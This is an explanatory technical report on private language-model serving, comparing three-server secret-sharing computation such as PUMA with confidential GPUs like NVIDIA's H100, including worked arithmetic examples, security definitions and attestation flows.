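# Three-Server Secure Computation and Confidential GPUs for Private Language Model Serving

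## What has to be protected when a language model is served, and from whom?

Private inference means running a trained AI model on computers whose operators cannot read what passes through them. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, this means hiding both the text that a user sends and receives and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds. Both are normally readable in a data centre, often on machines that belong to neither the user nor the company that made the model. Engineers have run real language models under two kinds of protection. One splits prompts and weights among three servers so that no single server can read either. The other runs the model inside processors and graphics chips (GPUs) that prevent the machine's owner from reading the data inside them.

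### How a service answers a prompt

A program called a tokenizer splits the text of a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running them one after another on a single GPU.

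*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on running such models under cryptographic protection, sets out the standard arithmetic of a layer. The layer first computes attention, softmax(QKᵀ + M)V, where the matrices Q, K and V are the token vectors multiplied by weights. The product QKᵀ scores how much each token matters to each other token, M adjusts the scores (in a chat model it keeps a token from drawing on later ones), and softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. Each token's vector becomes a mixture of information from the text so far. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, computing W₂·GeLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are weights and GeLU is a smooth curve that pushes negative inputs towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Llama models use a close relative of this network. Nearly all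 of the computation is multiplying weights by numbers derived from the prompt, so an ordinary server needs access to both.

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again for the next one, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes. Servers keep the K and V values of earlier tokens in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them. Data derived from the whole conversation therefore stays in GPU memory until the answer is complete. The model's weights stay there for as long as the service runs.

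### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Services can already encrypt the weights on disk, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects a prompt on its way to the data centre. Neither protects the data during computation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the mathematical operations work on the actual values, so the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. The server has to decrypt a weight before multiplying by it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read the plain value in memory.

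Messaging apps avoid the problem because their servers never compute on the messages. Apple explains in *Private Cloud Compute*, its description of a system for running AI requests in its own data centres, that end-to-end encryption keeps the operator from reading iMessages largely by preventing the service from processing the text, which a cloud model has to do. WhatsApp met the same difficulty when Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of unread messages. As Meta explained in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), models that run on servers ordinarily require the provider to see users' requests.

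Apple argues that outsiders generally cannot check a provider's promise not to look at user data, or not to keep it, and that the provider may break the promise by accident. A new software release might add a line of logging. A load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming requests and often where TLS ends, might record thousands of prompts while an engineer is tracing a fault.

### The three parties

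Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties, each of which would prefer not to have to trust the others.

- The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the operations. A company that has adapted someone else's model with its own proprietary data may count as the owner of the result.
- The user wants to hide prompts and answers.
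- The infrastructure provider supplies the machines. It has no secret of its own to protect here, but it wants to host the service while assuring the model owner and the user that it cannot read their data.

One company often fills several of these roles. For WhatsApp's AI features, Meta supplies the model, the software and the machines, so the task is to protect users from Meta. Apple likewise ran its private AI service only in its own data centres until it began working with Google and NVIDIA to run new workloads on Google Cloud, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. That made Google an infrastructure provider for Apple's users. The roles can also divide further. In *Security Model*, the documentation for its encrypted hosting service, Cohere counts four parties between a customer and an answer, because it treats the supplier of the weights, the serving software and the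 company that operates the service separately.

A system can hide the prompts, the weights, or both. If a provider decrypts prompts on arrival and forwards them to a sealed machine that holds the weights, it can read the prompts but not the weights. The stakes also differ, because prompts belong to many people and change with every request, whereas the weights are one set of files that serves everybody and that a thief needs to copy only once.

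Neither method prevents leakage through the model's answers. The user must be able to read them, so a determined customer can learn something about the model by questioning it. Dong and colleagues say explicitly that their system does not prevent such attacks.

### The adversaries

The cloud administrator is the most obvious threat, because the job comes with the necessary access. A rented server is usually a virtual machine that shares a physical computer with others, all controlled by a program called a hypervisor. According to Cohere, whoever controls the hypervisor can read anything in the host's memory unless the hardware prevents it. Administrators can also expose data by accident, and Apple describes one who tries to back up data from a live server during an outage and copies users' text along with it. Providers restrict the privileges administrators use in such emergencies, but Apple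 considers it exceptionally hard to enforce those limits while the privileges are in use.

The model company's own staff pose a different risk, because their employer controls the serving software and may have reasons to read what passes through it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a promise to eligible business customers that OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request and that its personnel cannot review them. Automated systems still check the requests for misuse, and OpenAI argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It adds that some recent deployments of frontier models have required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content for monitoring. The promise also has a legal exception under which OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material,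 for manual review and reporting. Two users of ChatGPT, the consumer product, allege in a proposed class action complaint that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Outside intruders often get in by using insiders' access. Apple notes that ransomware groups try to steal administrators' credentials because those credentials open the privileged interfaces. A defence that holds against an administrator should therefore also hold against a thief with the administrator's password. It protects less against an intruder who finds a bug in a serving program that handles plain text. Meta plans for attackers of this kind, including those who use previously unknown software flaws or prompt injection (instructions planted in the text that a model reads). Its list of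 threat actors also includes suppliers with access to parts of the infrastructure, and users who target other users.

Physical access is probably the hardest threat for hardware-based protection to handle, because the infrastructure provider owns the building. Someone who can open the server may be able to chill the memory chips and read them after a shutdown, or probe the processor. Meta accepts that physical attacks may defeat the hardware's guarantees or let a compromised machine pass as genuine. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a residual risk. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might extract data from a machine while it is working, and tries to ensure such an attacker cannot steer a chosen person's requests to that machine.

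A court can order a provider to release users' conversations without any break-in. In December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed, as The News International reported in *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The order covered records that OpenAI already held. Protecting prompts during computation would not have changed the outcome if the company had then saved the conversations in readable form. Such protection helps against a court order only if the provider never obtains a readable copy.

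### Two ways to keep the operator out

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result on data that none of them can read. In the three-server system that Dong and colleagues built, the model owner and the user split their data into random shares and distribute these among the servers. The servers exchange messages to work through the model layer by layer, and hold only shares at the start and end of every layer. They send the final shares to the user, who combines them to read the answer. No single server can read any of the weights or text at any point. In 2023, the system took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights.

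The guarantee depends on how the servers behave. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending a false number to make the answer wrong or to trigger a response that leaks information. Cryptographers call a server corrupted if an adversary controls it, even if its owner is not to blame. The honest-majority assumption is that fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, which for three servers means at most one. Dong and colleagues prove security against only one semi-honest server. Two servers that pool their shares can read everything, even if each has followed the protocol, so the operators have to be independent. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, point out that this independence is difficult to guarantee when a single provider hosts all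 the servers in the same place.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator and operating system should be unable to read. Inside it, the model runs on plain values at much closer to normal speed. The processor prevents everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor, from accessing that memory, and disables debugging tools. For language models, the protected area usually spans two chips, a processor and a GPU. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside the processor's TEE, for example with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100 in confidential-computing mode, extends the protection to the accelerator. Cohere's service uses both and encrypts the link between them.

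None of this would help if the operator could secretly substitute a different program. Attestation guards against this by providing a hardware-signed statement of which device and software are running. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Every attestation depends on the manufacturer's key and its certificate chain, which together form the root of trust. The user's device compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends the prompt only if they match. A match identifies the software but doesn't show that it is secure. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch, it found several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, all of which Meta has patched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns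 that any input the fingerprint omits, and any missing check, can become a vulnerability.

The two methods also offer different protection. The three-server method rests on a mathematical argument that one server's shares reveal nothing. That argument fails if two operators combine their shares, so users have to trust them not to. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for TEEs, has a more modest aim, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. It wants to make reading a TEE's contents while the program runs no longer an economically or logically viable attack. Users of this hardware method have to trust the chip makers and the code inside the TEE.

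Fully homomorphic encryption lets one server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. This report leaves it out of the comparison because, in systems such as that of Fan and colleagues, the server holds the weights unencrypted, which leaves a model owner on rented machines unprotected. It is also still slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one forward pass of Llama 3 8B on a 128-token prompt took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

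## How can three servers run a model that none of them can read?

The three-server method splits numbers into pieces that the servers can still add and multiply. The servers can do additions without exchanging messages, and they need few messages even for very large matrix products. Most of the difficulty is in the small steps between the matrix products, such as softmax, which an ordinary GPU computes easily.

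### Splitting a number into shares

Replicated secret sharing splits a number into three random summands and gives each of three servers a different two of them. All arithmetic is modulo 2^ℓ, meaning that numbers run from 0 to 2^ℓ − 1 and then start again at 0, as they do in a 64-bit processor when ℓ is 64. To share a secret x, its owner picks x₀ and x₁ at random and computes x₂ = x − x₀ − x₁, so that

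x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ (mod 2^ℓ).

Server 0 receives x₀ and x₁, server 1 receives x₁ and x₂, and server 2 receives x₂ and x₀.

With a modulus of 16, an owner can share the number 5 as (9, 4, 8), because 9 + 4 + 8 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. Server 0 sees 9 and 4. The summand it lacks is equally likely to be any of the 16 possible values, and each would give a different secret, so server 0 learns nothing about x from the two it has. The same is true of the other two servers. More computing power would not help, because there is no key to guess. However, any two servers together have all three summands and can add them to recover x.

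### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose the servers also hold shares of y = 3, split as (2, 7, 10). To add x and y, each server adds the shares it already has, without sending any messages. The new summands are 9 + 2, 4 + 7 and 8 + 10, or (11, 11, 2) modulo 16. They total 24, which is 8 modulo 16. Multiplying a shared number by a publicly known one also requires no messages, since each server multiplies its own shares by the public number.

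Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (x₀ + x₁ + x₂)·(y₀ + y₁ + y₂) expands into nine partial products, and a term such as x₀·y₁ needs a machine that holds both x₀ and y₁. If each server had only one summand of each secret, no machine could compute it. Because each server has two, the three can divide all nine terms among themselves. Server i computes

zᵢ = xᵢ·yᵢ + xᵢ₊₁·yᵢ + xᵢ·yᵢ₊₁,

and z₀ + z₁ + z₂ equals x·y. In the example, z₀ = 18 + 8 + 63 = 89, which is 9 modulo 16. The other two servers get 12 and 10 in the same way. The total is 31, or 15 modulo 16, as it should be for 5 times 3.

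Each server now holds one summand of the product but needs two to continue computing, so it must get another from a neighbour. Sending the summands unmasked would leak information. If server 0 sent its 9 to server 2, which already knows x₀ = 9 and y₀ = 2, server 2 could work out that 2x₁ + 9y₁ = 7 modulo 16, which would cut the possible pairs of secrets from 256 to 16. *Efficient Protocols for Binary Fields in the 3-Party Honest Majority MPC Setting* (Savage and Thomson, 2024), a proposed internet standard that has since expired, warns that a recipient could use unmasked values like these to reconstruct the inputs.

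The servers therefore add random masks that cancel out. Each pair of servers agrees on a secret key once, at the start. For every multiplication, both servers in a pair feed their shared key and the same counter value into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. This gives them the same number without exchanging anything. The three numbers are r₀ (known to servers 2 and 0), r₁ (known to 0 and 1) and r₂ (known to 1 and 2). Server i adds rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁ to its zᵢ and sends the result to server i − 1. Across the three servers, each r is added once and subtracted once, so the total does not change. The recipient knows only one of the two numbers in the mask, so the message looks random to it. With r = (11, 6, 8), the example runs as follows.

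| Server | Shares of x | Shares of y | zᵢ | Mask | Message | Shares of x·y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 4 | 2, 7 | 9 | 5 | 14, to server 2 | 14, 10 |
| 1 | 4, 8 | 7, 10 | 12 | 14 | 10, to server 0 | 10, 7 |
| 2 | 8, 9 | 10, 2 | 10 | 13 | 7, to server 1 | 7, 14 |

The new summands 14, 10 and 7 again add up to 31, which is 15 modulo 16, and each server holds two of them in the same pattern as before. The servers can therefore use the result directly in the next calculation.

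Araki and colleagues proposed this multiplication protocol in 2016. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2019) restate it in *Practical Fully Secure Three-Party Computation via Sublinear Distributed Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and explain that three servers, of which at most one is corrupted, can multiply using ordinary arithmetic and one number sent per server, whereas two servers need heavier cryptography, such as homomorphic encryption. Two newer three-server schemes, Astra and Trio, move part of the work to a preparatory phase before the inputs arrive. Keller showed in *Rep3 Reloaded* (2025) that a protocol for one of these schemes can be translated into a protocol for another with the same total communication. Keller's implementation also showed that the preparatory phase needs a lot of storage.

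### Why large matrix products need little traffic

A model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion multiplications per token. If each server sent one 64-bit number per multiplication, it would send 56 gigabytes per token. To avoid this, each server adds these numbers together first and sends only the sums.

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, a sum of many pairwise products. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper on checking iris scans for duplicates, describes how each server can compute its zᵢ for every pair, add the results locally, and mask and send only the total. A dot product of two vectors with 4,000 entries therefore requires the same traffic as one multiplication. Since zᵢ can be rewritten as (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)·yᵢ + xᵢ·yᵢ₊₁, each server does only two ordinary products where an unprotected machine would do one.

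The traffic for multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × p matrix is therefore proportional to n·p, the size of the output, although the product takes n·m·p multiplications. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this with protocols that tolerate a corrupted majority, where traffic also grows with the size of both inputs, even with an optimisation designed for matrices. The difference is large for language models because their weight matrices are huge and the vectors they act on are small. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the vector of a single token takes 16.8 million multiplications, but each server sends only 4,096 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, and does not send its shares of the weights.

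The servers can also send all these messages at once. Cryptographers count communication in rounds, where a round is a set of messages the servers must exchange before any of them can continue. A matrix product of any size takes one round.

### Fractions and truncation

The sharing scheme works with whole numbers, but weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) are fractions, often negative. Systems usually handle this with fixed-point encoding. *Trident* (2019) uses the highest bit for the sign and a fixed number of the lowest bits for the fractional part. Dong and colleagues use 64-bit numbers with 18 fractional bits for LLaMA-7B, so their system stores 1.5 as 1.5 × 2¹⁸, or 393,216.

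Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits. The product of 1.5 and 1.5 is stored as 2.25 × 2³⁶, with 36 fractional bits instead of 18, and a few more multiplications would push the number past 64 bits. Systems therefore truncate after multiplying, which means they cut off the surplus fractional bits, as the survey *SoK* explains (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025). An ordinary computer does this with a single instruction that shifts the bits to the right.

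Three servers cannot divide a secret number by each shifting its own share. Suppose they hold 8 modulo 16 as (9, 4, 11) and want to divide by 4. Shifting each share gives (2, 1, 2), which totals 5, but the right answer is 2. The original shares add up to 24, which is 16 more than the secret. That extra 16 vanishes modulo 16, but dividing it by 4 leaves an error of about 4, which does not vanish. With only two shares of a small number, the total almost always exceeds the secret by exactly one modulus, so the servers can correct for it. *Spin* (2024) points out that two parties can therefore truncate without communicating. With three shares, the excess is one or two times the modulus with about equal probability, and no single server can tell which.

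*BLAZE* (2020) describes the solution introduced by ABY3, an influential three-server framework. The servers prepare shares of a random number r that none of them knows, and shares of the same r with its surplus bits removed. To truncate a secret v, they reveal v − r to one another, which reveals nothing about v because r is random. Each server then shifts v − r to remove its surplus bits, and together they add back the shortened r.

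The result can be off by one in the last place, because the servers round v − r and r separately. With 18 fractional bits, that error is about 0.000004, which hardly matters. Some versions also have a small chance of a much larger error when v − r wraps round. *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) puts that chance at 2^(ℓₓ − ℓ + 1), where ℓₓ is the number of bits that the data really use. For 40-bit data in 64-bit numbers, it is about one in eight million, but a large model can truncate millions of numbers in one pass, so designers need a wide margin or a better protocol. *Spin* uses a protocol with an error of at most one unit, as long as v stays within about half the available range. Dong and colleagues also specify truncation with an error of at most one unit.

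### Why comparisons and curves take many rounds

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that addition and multiplication cannot express directly. Many of them require checking whether one number is smaller than another, which is the same as checking whether their difference is negative. In fixed-point encoding, the top bit of the difference shows whether it is negative. But no server has that bit, and the top bits of the shares do not determine it.

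The shares of y = 3 show why. In binary, 2, 7 and 10 are 0010, 0111 and 1010. Their top bits are 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1 and would mark the secret as negative. But the lower three bits add up to 2 + 7 + 2 = 11, which doesn't fit in three bits, so a 1 carries into the top position and changes it to 0. Finding the sign of a shared number therefore requires finding that carry, which depends on every lower bit of all three shares.

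The servers solve this by adding the shares bit by bit without revealing them. They switch to Boolean sharing, which is the same scheme modulo 2. Exclusive-or, the counterpart of addition, again needs no messages, while a logical AND is a multiplication and needs one. An adder circuit contains long chains of ANDs, and the servers must finish each one before starting the next. Arranging the circuit as a tree shortens the chain but doesn't remove it. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sharing scheme but finds the same imbalance. Its matrix product takes one round once the inputs arrive, whereas ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the bit length.

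*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) analyses a network, much smaller than a language model, that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. With all the data and weights secret, the network needs about 435,000 comparisons per sample. Splitting numbers into bits for each comparison would take 1,727 rounds and 481 megabytes of traffic from each server. When the designers kept only the drug secret and adapted the model accordingly, the comparisons fell to 12,624 and the traffic to 13.2 megabytes, but the rounds fell only to 1,549. The servers handle comparisons within a layer in parallel, so the number of rounds depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence. The paper also reduces the 1,727 rounds to 90 with function secret sharing, a form of MPC that cuts communication during inference by preparing large one-time keys beforehand.

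Language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and the servers have to build these from additions, multiplications and comparisons. Dong and colleagues replace GELU, the curve in the feed-forward network, with 0 below −4, x above 3 and two polynomials in between. An ordinary program would compute only the piece that applies, but that choice would reveal something about the secret input, so the servers compute all four. They use three comparisons to produce a secret bit for each piece, which is 1 for the piece that applies and 0 for the others. They then multiply each piece by its bit and add the results. The system handles SiLU, a similar curve used in the LLaMA models, in the same way.

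Softmax is the most demanding of these functions. For each row of attention scores, the servers

- find the largest score through a series of comparisons and subtract it from the others, which keeps the exponentials small;
- compute an exponential for every score, which in this system takes five squarings, each of which has to wait for the one before it;
- add up the exponentials and find the reciprocal of the total, which takes further multiplications because shares cannot be divided directly;
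- multiply every exponential by that reciprocal.

Each of these steps takes several rounds. Earlier systems divided each entry of the row separately. Dong and colleagues noticed that every entry has the same divisor, so they could compute its reciprocal once and multiply all the entries by it in parallel. Together with their more efficient exponential, this cut softmax traffic by 76% on average compared with SecretFlow-SPU, the general-purpose framework they built on.

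Normalisation rescales each token's vector so that its entries stay in a standard range. The servers can easily compute the averages this requires, because averages are sums, but dividing by a square root is harder. They save some work by computing one over the square root in a single procedure and then multiplying the whole vector by it.

These substitutions change the model slightly, which could change its answers. Dong and colleagues compared the protected and ordinary versions of LLaMA-7B on 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The protected model scored slightly better, at 14.528 against 14.593, but a difference that small is probably noise. In one example they show, the two versions also generated the same text for more than 20 tokens. These results are weak evidence about long answers, where small errors have more chances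 to change which of two similarly likely tokens the model picks.

### One request through PUMA

The PUMA system involves a model owner, a client and three computing servers. The servers should belong to different cloud companies, and PUMA's designers, Dong and colleagues, suggest Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The model owner encodes every weight as a fixed-point number, splits it into three shares and sends each server a different pair. The owner does this once, before the service opens, and the servers reuse the same shares for every request. The owner does not have to rewrite the model, because PUMA takes a program written for a standard machine-learning library, translates each operation into the matching protocol, and substitutes its own versions of GELU and softmax.

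The client's device turns the prompt into token numbers, splits these into shares the same way the weights were split, and sends the shares to the servers.

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. A server that fetched row 4,071 would learn that the token was number 4,071, so the servers instead test the secret token number for equality against every entry in the vocabulary. This produces a list of secret bits with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the list by the table gives the right vector without any server learning which row it came from. Some earlier systems had the client prepare the list, which saves the servers the equality tests but requires removing a step from the published model. Dong and colleagues kept the tests, despite the extra work, so that existing models would run unaltered.

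The token vectors then go through the layers. The servers form Q, K and V by multiplying shared vectors by shared weights, exchanging one set of masked messages and truncating the results. They multiply Q by K in the same way, run the longer softmax procedure on the scores, and multiply the result by V. The feed-forward network requires two more matrix products, with an activation function between them. Because every layer begins and ends with replicated shares, the servers can chain as many layers as the model has.

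After the last layer, the client adds up the servers' shares of the output to get the result. Each additional token takes another pass through the model, as in an ordinary service. The servers do nearly all of the computing and exchange nearly all of the messages, and in 2023 they took minutes to produce each token.

### What the security definition covers

Cryptographers define privacy here by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one. In the imaginary version, a perfectly trustworthy party receives all the inputs, computes the function and hands each participant only the output due to it. The real protocol is secure if a server could learn nothing from it that it could not also learn from the imaginary one. Dong and colleagues state the condition for each server i and all possible inputs as

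{viewᵢ, outputs} ≈ {S(i, inputᵢ, outputᵢ), F(inputs)}.

The view is everything server i sees while the protocol runs, including its shares, its random numbers and every incoming message. F is the function to be computed. S, the simulator, is an efficient program that receives only server i's own input and output and must produce a convincing view. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. If such a simulator exists, a server learns nothing from the messages it collects, because it could have generated equally convincing ones from its own input and output.

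In the multiplication example, server 2 received 14, but the mask made every value from 0 to 15 equally likely, so a simulator can just draw a random number in that range. Boyle and colleagues prove that this works for a protocol that uses the same multiplication step. With truly random masks, the imitation is perfect, and nobody can detect it however much computing power they have. Practical systems generate masks with a pseudorandom function, and anyone who could tell the difference in that case could also break the function.

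The security proof for a whole model is built from proofs for its parts. Dong and colleagues show that their GELU, softmax, embedding and normalisation protocols are secure provided that the multiplications, comparisons and other operations inside them are, and they rely on published protocols for those operations. *ABY3 Protocols* gives a formal proof that two of the building blocks, multiplication and array shuffling, are secure against a semi-honest server. The proof covers the mathematical protocols rather than the software, so an implementation that generated predictable random numbers could still leak information.

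The definition covers a single semi-honest server, not servers that collude or send false messages. It also doesn't protect some information that the servers need to do their work. All three servers know the program they run, so they see the model's architecture, including the number of layers and the size of each matrix. A model owner may want to hide the architecture too, but this method protects only the weights. The servers can also see how many token numbers the client has shared and how many passes they run, which reveals the lengths of the prompt and the answer unless the client pads them. They may also know who sent the request.

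The definition also gives the user no evidence that the model owner shared the weights of the advertised model. It only requires the servers to compute correctly with whatever weights the owner shared. An owner could share the weights of a smaller, cheaper model with the same layout of layers, or of one altered to give biased answers, and the protocol would run exactly as before.

Anything someone can infer from the answers also counts as permitted leakage, because the trustworthy party in the imaginary version gives the user the correct output. A customer who sends many thousands of well-chosen prompts could use the answers to train an imitation of the model, or try to extract passages from its training data. Dong and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to results, as a possible countermeasure but leave it outside their design. The model owner is also less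 likely to notice such a customer than in an ordinary service, because neither the owner nor any single server can read the prompts.

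## How does a confidential GPU keep the machine's operator out?

A confidential GPU computes on plain values, so it protects them by blocking the ways the machine's owner could reach them. Attestation lets the user check that these are blocked before sending any data.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper-generation H100. It has published only an outline of the design, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by reading NVIDIA's patents and intercepting what its drivers send to the GPU.

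### One prompt on an H100 server

The H100 cannot protect a prompt by itself, because the program that serves the model runs on the server's main processor and handles the text first. That program therefore has to run in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key it creates for that virtual machine alone, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

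*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that serves Llama 3 8B from an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100. The user's device and the virtual machine exchange messages through a gateway that the user does not have to trust.

1. When the serving program starts, it generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the virtual machine.
2. The user's software (the client) asks for evidence. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU, and sends both to a verification service run by Intel. The service returns one signed token that covers the two reports. The client receives this token and the virtual machine's public key.
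3. The client checks the signature on the token, compares its contents with a list of acceptable values, and confirms that the public key belongs with the token.
4. The client combines its own private key with the virtual machine's public key to compute a shared secret, and encrypts the prompt with a key derived from it. The virtual machine can compute the same secret from its private key and the client's public key. The gateway sees only the two public keys, which are not enough.
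5. The gateway reads the address on the message and forwards the rest unopened.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, turns it into token numbers and sends these to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU runs the model and returns its results the same way.
7. The virtual machine encrypts the answer for the client. Before sending it, the program wipes the prompt and the K and V values that the model stored for it. *OpenPcc* cites earlier research in which such stored values were enough to reconstruct users' prompts.

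Without the public key check in step 3, an operator could take a genuine token from an honest machine, attach its own public key, and read whatever the client encrypted with that key. To prevent this, the token contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the virtual machine's public key and a random number from the verification service. The client recomputes the hash using the key it received and stops if the two hashes differ.

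Commercial services follow much the same pattern. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a system in which clients encrypt requests to keys generated inside the TEE, so Cohere's own load balancer handles only ciphertext. The system uses the same Intel service to check the evidence.

### Staging buffers on the link to the GPU

A GPU normally fetches its data straight from the server's memory, without involving the processor. It can't do this with a confidential virtual machine, because the processor blocks every outside device from the virtual machine's private memory. An operator could also attach an analyser to the PCIe connection between the processor and the GPU and record the traffic, as engineers routinely do.

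*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA works around both problems with staging buffers, which it calls bounce buffers. These are areas of ordinary shared memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all read. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine encrypts data in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it inside the GPU's protected memory. Results return by the same route in reverse.

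The driver and the GPU agree on keys for this traffic when the driver loads. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for hardware devices to identify themselves and set up an encrypted session. They then derive a separate key for each kind of traffic from the session's master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. The GPU's eight copy engines use 32 of them, four per engine, because ordinary programs and the operating system's drivers each have one key for data going in and another for data coming out.

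The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It attaches a tag to each message, and an altered message no longer matches its tag. It also mixes a counter into every encryption, so the same text encrypts differently each time. The sender and receiver each keep their own count. If an operator records a valid message and resends it later, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag does not match and decryption fails.

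The counter must never repeat under the same key, so the software has to change keys before the counter runs out. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the H100's eight-GPU mode cannot change keys this way. An application that exhausts the counter crashes, and the user has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

Some of what passes between the driver and the GPU is unencrypted, although Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues read the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as an operator could, while the driver was sending commands to the GPU. They found that the contents of the commands were encrypted, but the headers, the queue positions and a table of memory addresses were not. An operator can use these to follow when the driver issues commands, and might be able to repeat or drop some of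 them. The time a large transfer takes also reveals something about its size, but none of this reveals the text of a prompt.

The evidence is weaker for prompts and weights, the data that matters most. They reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, whose relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, as expected if it encrypts everything it sends. But they describe their account of this path as speculation and mark its security as unknown.

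### Barriers inside the GPU

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read a GPU's memory and control registers through windows that the GPU opens on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, the H100 sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks access to it through these windows. A firewall also hides most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that read the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned such a value. Some of these must remain readable so that the host can manage the card. NVIDIA has not published what each one does, and Gu and colleagues ask it to.

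A second barrier restricts the GPU's own circuits. Once a compute engine has touched the protected region, the hardware blocks it from reaching any memory outside, and any attempt causes a fault. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore cannot simply write a prompt into unprotected memory for the operator to collect. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt whatever they take out.

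Debugging features would offer another way in, since engineers designed them to expose what a chip is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur list several that confidential mode disables or restricts:

- JTAG, a standard electrical interface for examining chips, stops working.
- The server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance, can no longer reach users' data and sees only general information about the card's health.
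- The performance counters stop, because detailed counts of the GPU's activity could help someone infer what it is processing.

Developers need those counters to tune their programs, so NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Users need to be able to tell the two modes apart. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until something, normally the attestation software, sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA notes that the flag is already set in development mode, so the GPU will run a model without any check. The attestation report identifies the mode, and attestation fails in development mode, but this only helps clients that request the report.

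When a user releases the GPU, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the next user or the host can read it.

### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The H100 encrypts data that leaves its protected region, but data in its main memory is in plaintext. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its memory. *OpenPcc* incorrectly states that confidential mode encrypts GPU memory with a key that changes each time the power is cycled. *Mind the Trust Gap*, an account of a Stanford prototype by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, makes a similar error in stating that all code and data on the H100 are encrypted.

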